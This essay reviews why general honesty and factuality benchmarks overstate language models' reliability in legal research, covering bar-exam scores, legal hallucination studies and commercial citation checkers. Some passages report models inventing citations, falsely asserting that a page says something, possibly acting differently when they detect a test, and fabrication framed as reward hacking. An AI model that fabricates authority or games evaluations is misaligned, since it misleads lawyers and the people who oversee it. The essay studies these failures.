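Most American states require people to pass the bar exam to practice law. The version that most states use, the Uniform Bar Exam, has 200 multiple-choice questions, six essays and two practical assignments. A typical multiple-choice question describes a dispute and offers four possible outcomes. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers.

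That ranking was probably too generous. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) pointed out that it relied on February exams, which many people take after failing in July. He estimated that GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile of July test takers overall and at about the 48th on the essays. GPT-4 still passed, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

A more important limitation for legal research is that candidates don't have to find any law. They answer the multiple-choice questions and essays from memory and can earn full marks without citing a case. The practical assignments involve working with authorities, but the examiners supply them. A candidate could therefore get a perfect score and still invent citations whenever someone asked for them.

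*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is a broader test made up of 162 tasks. One task is to decide whether a piece of evidence is hearsay, roughly an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. For example, evidence that David set a school track record, offered to show that he is fast, is not hearsay. Other tasks involve classifying contract clauses or recalling legal rules.

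LegalBench covers many legal skills, and a few of its tasks concern citations. But most tasks supply the relevant text or facts and ask for a label or a very short answer. No task requires a model to search case law, reconcile what it finds and write an answer with sources. A model's average score is also a poor guide to its performance on any one task, because good results on contracts could offset poor recall of rules.

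A newer test from the legal AI company Harvey is closer to a lawyer's work. Artificial Analysis runs a version with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas, each requiring an AI agent to produce a complete piece of work. A panel of three judges grades each piece, and a single material hallucination reduces its score to zero even if it meets every other requirement. The hallucination check compares the work with the documents supplied for the task. It should catch a misquoted contract, but it might miss reliance on an overruled case, depending on what those documents contain.

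### Scores as evidence of reliability

*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2023) has four authors, two of whom worked at Casetext. The company had a direct interest in the result because its product, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4. The exam tested GPT-4 on its own, so the score was evidence about one component of CoCounsel and did not measure how reliably the product found or cited cases.

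AI laboratories often publish benchmarks on which their own models score highest. SimpleQA Verified, written by Google researchers, reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-5. Google also created FACTS Grounding, on which a Gemini model was an early leader. This is a reason to look closely at the methods, but it does not show that the results were biased. Gemini 2.5 Pro also led on OpenAI's original SimpleQA, and the FACTS Grounding judges included models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

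OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows that a company's figures for its own models can be hard to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page from September 3. The page listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% in the first copies, 2% later that day, and 4.2% again by the time she wrote. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told her it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance.

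Scores often change slightly before a launch because they depend on the exact version of the model and its settings. The lack of detail is a bigger problem. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document for the model contained "barely any details" about the hallucination test and did not state how many questions it had. Without the questions and the definition of a hallucination, nobody outside the company can explain why the model's hallucination rate was 4.2% on OpenAI's test and 50% on AA-Omniscience.

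Independent scores can also become misleading when other people repeat them. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) called Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate", attributing this to benchmarks. A week earlier, Artificial Analysis had ranked it second, behind Argon. The headline also omitted that the 11% rate applies only to questions that Carbon failed to answer correctly.

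## Why did those benchmarks overstate reliability in legal work?

General honesty and factuality benchmarks overstated language models' reliability in legal work mainly because they test a different task. Most check short facts, and none of the main ones checks whether an authority supports a legal claim in a particular court on a particular date. Scoring rules that reward guessing made the problem worse. The scores are still somewhat informative, because stronger models usually make fewer legal errors too.

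### Evidence of a gap

No published study appears to compare a model's score on a general honesty or factuality benchmark with the same model's error rate in a commercial legal product. The evidence for a gap therefore comes from separate studies, which used different questions and defined errors differently.

The closest comparison is *HalluHard*, in which Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) gave models legal questions, most of them from the 2024 audit, and told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. Software then looked up the sources on the web and counted a claim as hallucinated if its source did not exist or did not support it. The paper also quotes earlier results for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on SimpleQA and on LongFact, which tests each fact in long answers about well-documented topics.

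| Test | Model | Web search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | GPT-5 family | No | About 1% of facts wrong |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking | Yes | 95.1% of answers right |
| *HalluHard*, legal questions | GPT-5-thinking | No | 46.9% of claims hallucinated |

LongFact is the fairer comparison because, like the legal test, it used long answers written without search. But LongFact only checks whether a fact is true, while in the legal test a true claim also fails if it cites the wrong source. The checking software agreed with human graders only about 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and that trial used scientific papers rather than court decisions. Errors of that size could not explain the difference between 1% and 47%.

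General scores can also rank models in the wrong order. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues compared their AA-Omniscience results with an index that combines ten benchmarks of general ability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the index but guessed so often that they did poorly on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on the index but well on AA-Omniscience. The order also changed by field, with Claude 4.1 Opus leading in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

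### Scoring that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because most tests reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses one point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so the model scores higher by saying "I don't know".

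The penalty can be set to match the confidence that a task requires. If a right answer earns one point and only answers with a probability above t are worth giving, a wrong answer should cost t / (1 − t) points. A guess with probability p then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. A lawyer who wanted answers only when the model was at least 90% likely to be right would set the penalty at nine points. Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state such a threshold in the instructions. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and one gave partial credit at most. Developers train models to do well on tests like these, so models keep guessing when they are unsure.

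Right-or-wrong marking also hides errors from readers, because an accuracy score doesn't separate wrong answers from unanswered questions. In the 2025 AA-Omniscience results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates work out to about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions for Grok 4 and about 49 for GPT-5.

Scoring cannot fully explain the overstatement, however, because AA-Omniscience already subtracts points for wrong answers and SimpleQA reports refusals separately. Kalai and colleagues respond that a few such tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing.

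A better incentive also does not give a model knowledge it lacks. Chen and colleagues told three small open models not to guess when they were unsure of a legal citation. The share of failed answers that named a specific authority fell from 100% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 90% to 70% for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100% to 98% for Mistral 7B. The share of correct answers stayed near zero for all three. Better scoring might therefore replace many false citations with blanks, which would be safer for a lawyer but would not find the right case.

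The theory also explains invented cases better than misread ones, because a model that misstates a decision it has just retrieved may have no internal signal of uncertainty.

### Long answers and long conversations

A model that is usually right about single facts can still produce many flawed memos. If an answer makes 20 statements, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

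1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

A test with one fact per question would show an error rate of 2%, while a lawyer would find an error in a third of the answers. For 95% of such answers to be free of errors, the error rate per statement could be no higher than about 0.26%. In practice errors probably cluster, so fewer answers would contain errors, but those that did would contain several.

Answer length explains why a small error rate matters, but not why the rate is so much higher in law. LongFact and the legal part of *HalluHard* both count errors per claim, so longer answers do not automatically raise the rate.

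In the legal test, Fan and colleagues used another model to generate two follow-up questions, and the hallucination rate rose in later turns. Across the subjects where they checked citations, between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer appeared again later. A model's earlier answers become part of its input, so later answers can build on its mistakes. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) criticizes earlier hallucination tests, including legal ones, for scoring single answers and ignoring the many steps of real work with search tools.

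### True statements and applicable law

A factual benchmark needs questions with one undisputed answer. Legal questions often have no such answer, and the right answer can depend on the court, the date and the stage of the case. For example, a plaintiff in most civil trials must prove the claim on the balance of the evidence. That statement is misleading as advice on what the first court filing must contain, because a plaintiff does not have to prove anything at that stage.

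Taranukhin and Shwartz list other errors that common scores can miss, such as presenting a dissent or a trial court's ruling as controlling law. They find similar gaps in two legal benchmarks. LegalHalBench checks whether the cited statutes exist and are relevant, and CitaLaw checks whether a sentence matches its citation, but neither fully records whether the source binds the court. They predict that the difference between common scores and legal reliability will be largest for such errors. They have tested their method only on answers they wrote themselves, so the prediction is untested on real products.

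The evidence on dates is stronger. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the old law still governs many disputes about earlier events. For instance, a court deciding a case in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016 may have to apply the old rules. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the facts and claims from real civil cases and asked which provisions applied. Their score was the share of provisions that the model and the court both chose, in the same version, out of all the provisions either chose.

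With reasoning modes on where available, all nine models scored above 0.70 when the new code applied and below 0.25 when the old law did. Most of their errors came from applying the new code to old cases. Yet they had much of the knowledge they needed. Shown a provision on its own, they identified its statute 88% to 100% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about when each version applies. They would therefore have scored very well on a test of legal facts.

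Scores on general reasoning tests barely predicted which models would handle the old-law cases best. Huang and colleagues compared the results with three well-known benchmarks of science, academic and coding problems and found rank correlations of only 0.15 to 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Qwen3-30B, a relatively small model running without its reasoning mode, scored 0.29, while Claude Opus 4.6 never exceeded 0.03. These benchmarks measure reasoning rather than honesty, and the cases come from one country's civil law, but the result shows that a strong general score can be a poor predictor of a specific legal skill.

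### Tests that supply the document

Tests such as FACTS Grounding supply the document that the answer should come from, but a legal product has to find it first. Magesh and colleagues point out that many popular datasets for testing search contain questions with a clear answer somewhere in the collection, while a new legal question may have no document that settles it. In their audit, relying on inapplicable authority was a common cause of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and a test that supplies the document would not catch this error.

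This explanation fits Westlaw's tool less well. Most of its hallucinated answers involved misread or misapplied text, and a document test is designed to catch at least some of those errors. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) even argues that lawyers' core need is often to check a claim against a specific source they already have. FACTS Grounding probably falls short here because it leaves out tasks that require complex reasoning. A model can summarize a lease accurately and still confuse a court's holding with an argument the court rejected.

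### Familiar facts and obscure cases

Kalai and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why models make more errors about obscure facts. Some facts are arbitrary, in the sense that nothing else in the training text helps a model work them out. A person's birthday is one example. For such facts, they prove a lower limit on the error rate of a model that has only learned to predict text:

error rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once in training − small corrections

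If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. One of the corrections to this estimate depends on calibration, so a badly calibrated model could make fewer errors than this, for example by always saying "I don't know."

A decision's first page number and the name of the judge who wrote it are arbitrary in the same way, and the training text may mention them only once for a little-known case. A holding is less arbitrary because a model can often infer it from the general rule, so the theorem applies better to false citations than to false statements of law. Later training and search can also change the error rate.

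LongFact fits this explanation well because its topics are widely documented. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience fit it badly, since their questions were chosen because models found them difficult. SimpleQA became easy only once models could search, because a web page usually states the short answer.

Tests that use invented people or events have a different weakness. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to decline when the item was invented and to guess when it was real. Fan and colleagues suggest that models retain some traces of obscure items, which make them more likely to guess. If that is also true of case law, a model that refuses to describe a fictional decision may still invent the holding of a real one from a small trial court.

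Calibration scores also depend on difficulty. Michael and colleagues found that almost all of their 11 models were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The models tended to be overconfident on logic puzzles and when judging whether a supplied answer was false. A company that measured calibration only on the easier tests could conclude that its model was too cautious, but lawyers would then find it overconfident on hard questions.

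### Honest errors and suspected tests

An honesty test such as MASK measures only whether a model contradicts itself, so a model that is consistently wrong about the law can still score highly.

However, the line between a lie and a sincere error is not always clear. The models in the Chinese study answered neutral questions about the old law correctly but then applied the new law to a case. In the experiment on false claims described earlier, all eight models corrected fewer claims when they were part of a work request. A test built on contradictions might catch errors like these if it used ordinary legal assignments instead of pressure to lie.

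Models might also behave differently when they detect signs of a test, which would inflate benchmark scores if they answered more carefully than in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues varied the models, prompts or settings in their legal tests but did not set out to measure this effect, so we can't tell from their results whether it changes legal answers. Researchers could test this by presenting the same problem and facts as an exam question and as a client's email.

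Even if the effect exists, it could explain only some errors. A model that detects signs of a test might decline more often or check its work, but this would not help it recall a citation it never learned. Kalai and colleagues describe almost the opposite problem, in which models are always in "test-taking" mode and so guess for real users just as they would in an exam.

### The model and the product

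A benchmark score measures a model under particular settings, while lawyers use products that add their own search and instructions. The vendor also chooses how much the model reasons before answering. In the legal part of *HalluHard*, changing this setting alone considerably changed GPT-5.2's hallucination rate.

| GPT-5.2's reasoning effort | Legal claims hallucinated |
|---|---|
| None | 46.4% |
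| Low | 28.8% |
| Medium | 33.5% |
| High | 25.7% |

Raising the effort setting did not always help. The medium setting did worse than the low one, and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting Fan and colleagues tried.

Web search also had mixed effects. It lowered Opus 4.5's rate on legal questions from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2-thinking's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. The results for scientific questions suggest why search can disappoint, since a model can find a real source and still describe it incorrectly. With search, the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims that cited a false reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of the claims, down from 73.8%.

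A vendor's instructions to the model can matter just as much. Huang and colleagues added a short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applied to them, without giving the rule or the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from about 0.14 to about 0.50, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose only to between 0.10 and 0.13. The correlations with general reasoning scores also rose, to between 0.47 and 0.70. General ability seems to have helped once the prompt directed the models to the right issue.

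A product can therefore be better or worse than its model's benchmark scores suggest. In the 2024 audit, Westlaw's tool hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did alone but gave fewer accurate answers. A vendor that changes the model, the search or the instructions would need to test the whole product again.

### Do stronger models make fewer legal errors?

The best objection to this argument is that the highest legal error rates come from old models. Dahl and colleagues found error rates of at least 58%, but they tested 2023 models without search, and GPT-4, the strongest of them, made the fewest errors. Fan and colleagues also found that stronger models made fewer errors within two newer families, again without search.

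| OpenAI model | Legal claims hallucinated | Anthropic model | Legal claims hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | | |

Much stronger models have replaced all of these, and their rates are probably lower.

Legal exam scores also predict some practical legal skills fairly well. *LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models and model settings on 861 exam questions from four countries and 276 prompts based on real Chinese judgments. Each prompt called for an argument for or against the court's position. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.82, but it falls to about 0.72 without Llama 3.1 8B, a very weak model.

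Software graded most of the answers, and its scores for individual case analyses agreed only weakly with those of two lawyers (a correlation of 0.31). But the lawyers' average score for each model, based on ten prompts, gives almost the same correlations with the exam results, 0.81 and 0.72. The automatic grading therefore probably doesn't explain the link between exams and case analysis. The models were still weaker at citing relevant law, averaging 67 out of 100, compared with 73 for the quality of their arguments.

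Other studies found exceptions. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* found that o3 gave false references to laws and precedents more often than the other models did. In the drafting test described earlier, GPT-5.1 also invented more citations than an older GPT-4o model. Chen and colleagues found that larger models were only slightly better at recalling American citations. Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.8 out of 100, and the 8B version scored 1.5. Of their 21 models, GPT-5-mini was the best at matching a set of facts to the right case but only 15th at recalling the authorities a court had cited.

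A model's skill at one legal task can also be a poor predictor of its skill at another. *LexGenius* (2025) found mostly low correlations between different legal abilities across 12 models. *LexRubric* (2026), a test of Chinese legal tasks, found that the leading general models beat most models built for law, but that most of the strong models did better on exam questions than on giving legal advice.

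General benchmark scores could correlate highly with scores in legal work and still overstate reliability there. If every model scored 30 points lower in legal work than on a general benchmark, the correlation would be perfect and the benchmark would rank the models correctly, but it would overstate each one's reliability by 30 points. A law firm can reasonably use general scores to decide which models to try, but it needs an error rate from legal work to decide how carefully to check the answers.

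## What should a test of legal reliability measure, and can software check citations?

A test of legal reliability should check whether the authority behind each claim supports it for the user's court, date and facts. Such checking takes lawyers' time, and nobody appears to have published a test of this kind for a commercial product. Software can already do part of this checking. In 2026 tests, the best systems caught almost every citation to a nonexistent case but missed many real cases cited for the wrong point and often flagged correct citations.

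### Judging each claim by its authority

The legal-warrant test proposed by Taranukhin and Shwartz, described earlier, checks whether an answer's authorities support its claims. It covers only "consequential" claims, which could change what the user does, such as a claim about a deadline or the choice of court. For each claim, the grader records the jurisdiction, court, date and stage of the case, because the same claim can be warranted in one setting but not another.

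Suppose a prisoner in North Carolina asks a legal AI tool whether he can sue a state prison guard under the Constitution for carelessly losing his radio, and how long he has. Suppose the tool answers, "Yes. Careless loss of property is a deprivation under the due process clause (*Parratt v. Taylor*). You have two years to sue (*Browning v. Pendleton*). If you lose, you have 30 days to appeal (Rule 4(a)(1)(A))."

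| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness is enough | Out of scope | *Daniels v. Williams* overruled *Parratt* on this point in 1986 |
| Two years to sue | Out of scope | *Browning* is a Sixth Circuit decision about Ohio, and North Carolina's limit is three years |
| 30 days to appeal | Direct support | The rule sets this limit for civil cases with no federal party |

All three authorities are real and on topic, so a test that checked only those two things would pass the whole answer. The third claim would fail if the guard worked at a federal prison, because the limit would then be 60 days. The proposal's five other labels are for authorities that support a claim by inference, support only part of it, contradict it or don't address it, and for claims where the law is unsettled.

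Graders also judge how the tool responded. It can answer, narrow the question, ask for missing facts, warn, correct a false premise or decline, and a good response often combines several of these. In this example, the tool should have told the prisoner that carelessness is not enough. On high-risk questions, an answer that states an unsupported deadline as settled law scores zero for this part. Declining every question is also unsafe because it withholds information that the authorities support. A lawyer's argument for changing the law can pass if the answer states the current law accurately, identifies the argument as an argument and discloses contrary authority.

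Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time, plus setup. That allows 10 to 20 minutes per question to draft the record and 20 to 40 minutes for legal review. With three sample answers per question, the benchmark would contain 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claims and authorities, which leaves about five minutes for each pair. Five minutes seems optimistic for claims that require reading a long opinion, and Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that hard questions may take longer. Graders would have to repeat much of the work for each new product, because its answers would contain different claims. A language model could suggest labels, but an expert would still need to confirm the high-risk ones, since automated judges can make the same mistakes as the tools they grade.

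The proposal is worth the extra work only if it finds problems that simpler tests miss. Taranukhin and Shwartz say their case would be weaker if the extra records rarely changed how systems rank or which errors graders find. That remains untested on real products.

### Finding planted errors in briefs

Liu and colleagues tested whether software can do some of this checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI to write them, and planted errors in half. They added 300 statements of holdings, most of them false, written by older models. They then asked systems to mark the false passages in 390 of the 1,300 excerpts.

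Three measures describe the results:

precision = real errors flagged / all flags

recall = real errors flagged / all real errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, and is low if either one is low.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
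| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and search tools | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

With search tools, GPT-5 found most of the errors, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors. Claude Code had the higher F1 score, but GPT-5 may still be the better choice for someone whose main concern is missing an error.

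GPT-5's true precision may be somewhat higher, because some of its apparent false alarms about page numbers or holdings could be real errors. The team does not report rechecking those flags. When it rechecked GPT-5's flags for nonexistent cases, wrong names and misquotations, it found more than ten mistakes by the briefs' human authors, such as a citation to volume 216 that should have been to volume 276, and corrected the answer key.

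Recall varied greatly with the type of error:

| Planted error | GPT-5 with tools | Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 100% |
| Case name and citation do not match | 100% | 100% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 79% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83% | 60% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 19% |

The perfect scores on nonexistent citations come from an easy version of the task, because the test citations named series of law reports that do not exist. A chatbot's invented case often has a citation in a real series, though a database search should still expose most of these cases. The low scores on page numbers are partly due to missing data, since 19.9% of the opinions that the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

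GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, such as looking up a citation or searching an opinion, and reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of them. The excerpts contained about 3.5 citations each, so a brief with 100 citations would take roughly 440 steps at the same rate. Newer models than GPT-5 and Opus 4.8 are available, but no results for them on this test appear to be public.

### The right case at the wrong page

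Verma gave 14 models and model settings the text of the cited page, so they didn't have to search for it, and asked whether the page supported the claim. They often missed citations to the wrong page of the right case. They did better on legal briefs, where they caught 52% to 83% of these errors, than on court opinions.

In one example, a court opinion quoted an earlier case as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number from 364 to 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" a sentence that is not there. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 errors that Verma examined involved a similar false explanation, which would further mislead a lawyer who read it instead of the page.

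When GPT-5 missed a wrong page in a passage with a quotation, the quoted words did not appear on that page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could catch many of these errors without a language model, though it would need to allow for ellipses, brackets and scanning mistakes.

Verma also told the models to check for the quoted words and for support on that specific page. GPT-5's recall on court opinions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but so did the share of valid citations it rejected, from 11.6% to 16.9%. The other models showed the same trade-off. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only about 5% of valid citations under either prompt, but it still missed almost half of the wrong pages in court opinions with the new instructions.

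These recall figures may be slightly too low, because another page of the same case can also support the claim. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels for 84% to 88% of the citations they checked.

### Claims the court never addressed

*When Citations Mislead?* tested seven models on 3,396 short claims about decisions of New York's highest court. Each model received the full decision and had to classify the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time. It may have had an advantage, since the researchers had also used it to extract the real examples they based the claims on.

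Across the seven models, 4.3% of claims that the decision contradicted were wrongly accepted as supported, compared with 15.4% of claims it did not address. A model can reject a contradicted claim by finding the passage that conflicts with it, but to reject an unaddressed claim it has to establish that nothing in the decision supports it. Llama 3.3 70B was right 81% of the time overall, yet accepted almost half of the unaddressed claims. A single accuracy figure would have hidden this weakness, which is serious in a citation checker.

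Some of these errors are debatable. One claim was that a case involved "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision doesn't name this offense and only cites the section of New York's traffic law that covers it, so the researchers labeled the claim unaddressed. Most lawyers would accept the claim, and Taranukhin and Shwartz's scheme could label it as supported by inference.

The researchers suggest combining several models, since all seven were wrong on only eight claims. But four or more models were wrong on 4.7% of the claims, so a simple majority vote could make more errors than Gemini 3 Flash did alone. A combination would have to give more weight to the better models, or send disagreements to a person.

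### Why precision falls when errors are rare

About a quarter of the citations in Liu and colleagues' dataset contained an error, probably far more than in a careful lawyer's brief. Suppose that a share *e* of a brief's citations are wrong, and that a checker catches a share *R* of the errors and raises *f* false alarms per correct citation. Then:

precision = e × R / (e × R + (1 − e) × f)

If the test excerpts had the same share of errors as the full dataset, the results imply that *f* was about 0.40 for GPT-5 with tools and 0.06 for Claude Code. The table shows what would happen if *R* and *f* stayed the same in briefs with fewer errors.

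| Share of citations with an error | Precision, GPT-5 with tools | Precision, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (about the share in the dataset) | 41% | 76% |
| 10% | 19% | 52% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

In a brief with 100 citations and one error, GPT-5 would raise about 40 false alarms. Claude Code would raise about six, which a lawyer could check quickly, but it would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing the error.

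The lawyer who signs a brief needs to check every citation anyway, so these systems are best used as a second check afterward. They could save more time for judges and opposing lawyers, who often can't read every cited case and need to decide where to look first. An unchecked AI draft is also likely to contain more errors than a careful brief, so a larger share of the flags would be correct.

### Who can look up a case

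Liu and colleagues' systems relied mainly on CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions run by a nonprofit. About 10% of the 27,949 different citations in the briefs the team first collected were missing from the database. Most of these used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that had no match in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

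A checker should therefore have a separate label for citations it cannot verify. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) labels legal citations missing from CourtListener as unverifiable instead of fabricated. This avoids false accusations, but someone still has to look for the case, and Liu and colleagues note that commercial services can charge up to $100 per search.

A person without a Westlaw subscription may be unable to tell whether a citation such as "2022 WL 4637582" refers to a real case. The lawyer in *Flycatcher*, who repeatedly filed invented cases, raised this problem in his defense. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* rejects the excuse, since he could have used Westlaw at a nearby law library, but agrees that the problem is real. It suggests that Westlaw and Lexis should let anyone verify their citation numbers, and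 that trial courts should require lawyers to attach unpublished opinions. Federal appeals courts already require a copy if the opinion is not in a publicly accessible database.

Software cannot easily check citations even in Canada, where the free national database, CanLII, has nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII does not allow automated agents to use it.

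CourtListener also does not show whether a case is still good law. A checker needs a citator for that, and even the leading citators often disagree. Legaltech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a 2018 study by the law librarian Paul Hellyer, who examined 357 instances in which at least one of three citators reported that a later case had treated an earlier one negatively. All three agreed on only 53. Hellyer put the failure rate at 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for Bloomberg's BCite. These rates apply to a sample of likely negative treatments, not to all citator results, but they show that a checker can repeat errors from the citator it relies on.

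### Checkers on sale

Many companies now sell citation checkers. Black surveys seven of them in *Fighting Hallucinations*, written for the ABA Journal. Some are free, while BrentWorks CiteSentinel starts at $19.99 per document. Black advises lawyers to ask how accurate a product is and which case databases it uses, but she does not report error rates.

The products check different things. LexisNexis (2024) introduced a tool that runs the citations in an uploaded document through Shepard's, which shows whether the cases are still good law but not whether they support the document's claims. Clearbrief, a drafting program, scores each sentence against its cited source and flags low scores. If the score depends mainly on similar meaning, Clearbrief could mistake a passage on the right topic for support, which is the weakness Verma found. Users may also have to upload cases that are available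 only on Westlaw, according to LawNext's *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). Descrybe sells a checker that labels claims as supported, partially supported or unsupported, or reports that it has too little of the source text to decide. These labels are closer to Taranukhin and Shwartz's proposal.

Thomson Reuters added a feature to Westlaw's Quick Check in October 2024 that looks for quotations taken out of context and explains what may be wrong with them. The company's *Quick Check Mischaracterization Identification* (2024) includes customer praise but no error rate. *Skill*, its help page for the CoCounsel version, warns that the tool needs quotations to analyze. If a document has none, the tool reports "0 potential mischaracterizations". A hurried lawyer could take this as a clean result, even if the brief misrepresents every case it paraphrases. The feature also requires subscriptions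 to both CoCounsel and Westlaw.

The legal software company Filevine has published the most detailed vendor test. *Solving Hallucinations with LOIS* reports the results of running its citation checker on 68 federal filings by lawyers in cases where a judge had already found problems with the citations. The tool verified 61.8% of the 2,073 citations and flagged the other 38.2%, or about 12 per filing. It classed 8.4% of all citations as severe problems.

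Filevine reports that the tool caught the citations judges had specifically identified. One filing had added the word "first" to a statute's time limit, which made two years of claims appear too late. But the company acknowledges that it did not measure false positives or false negatives, and that some flagged citations were not confirmed errors. Every filing came from a case with known problems, so finding at least one issue in each is weak evidence of accuracy.

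There is much less independent evidence. A LawNext journalist uploaded the *Mata* filing to LawDroid's CiteCheck AI, which identified all the invented cases in about 50 seconds (LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025)). The demonstration is useful but limited, because invented cases are the easiest errors to catch. No independent test appears to have measured the precision and recall of any commercial checker. Liu and colleagues say their dataset could help public agencies audit such tools before buying them. Filevine could also run its checker on carefully prepared briefs from before 2022 to measure how often it flags correct citations.
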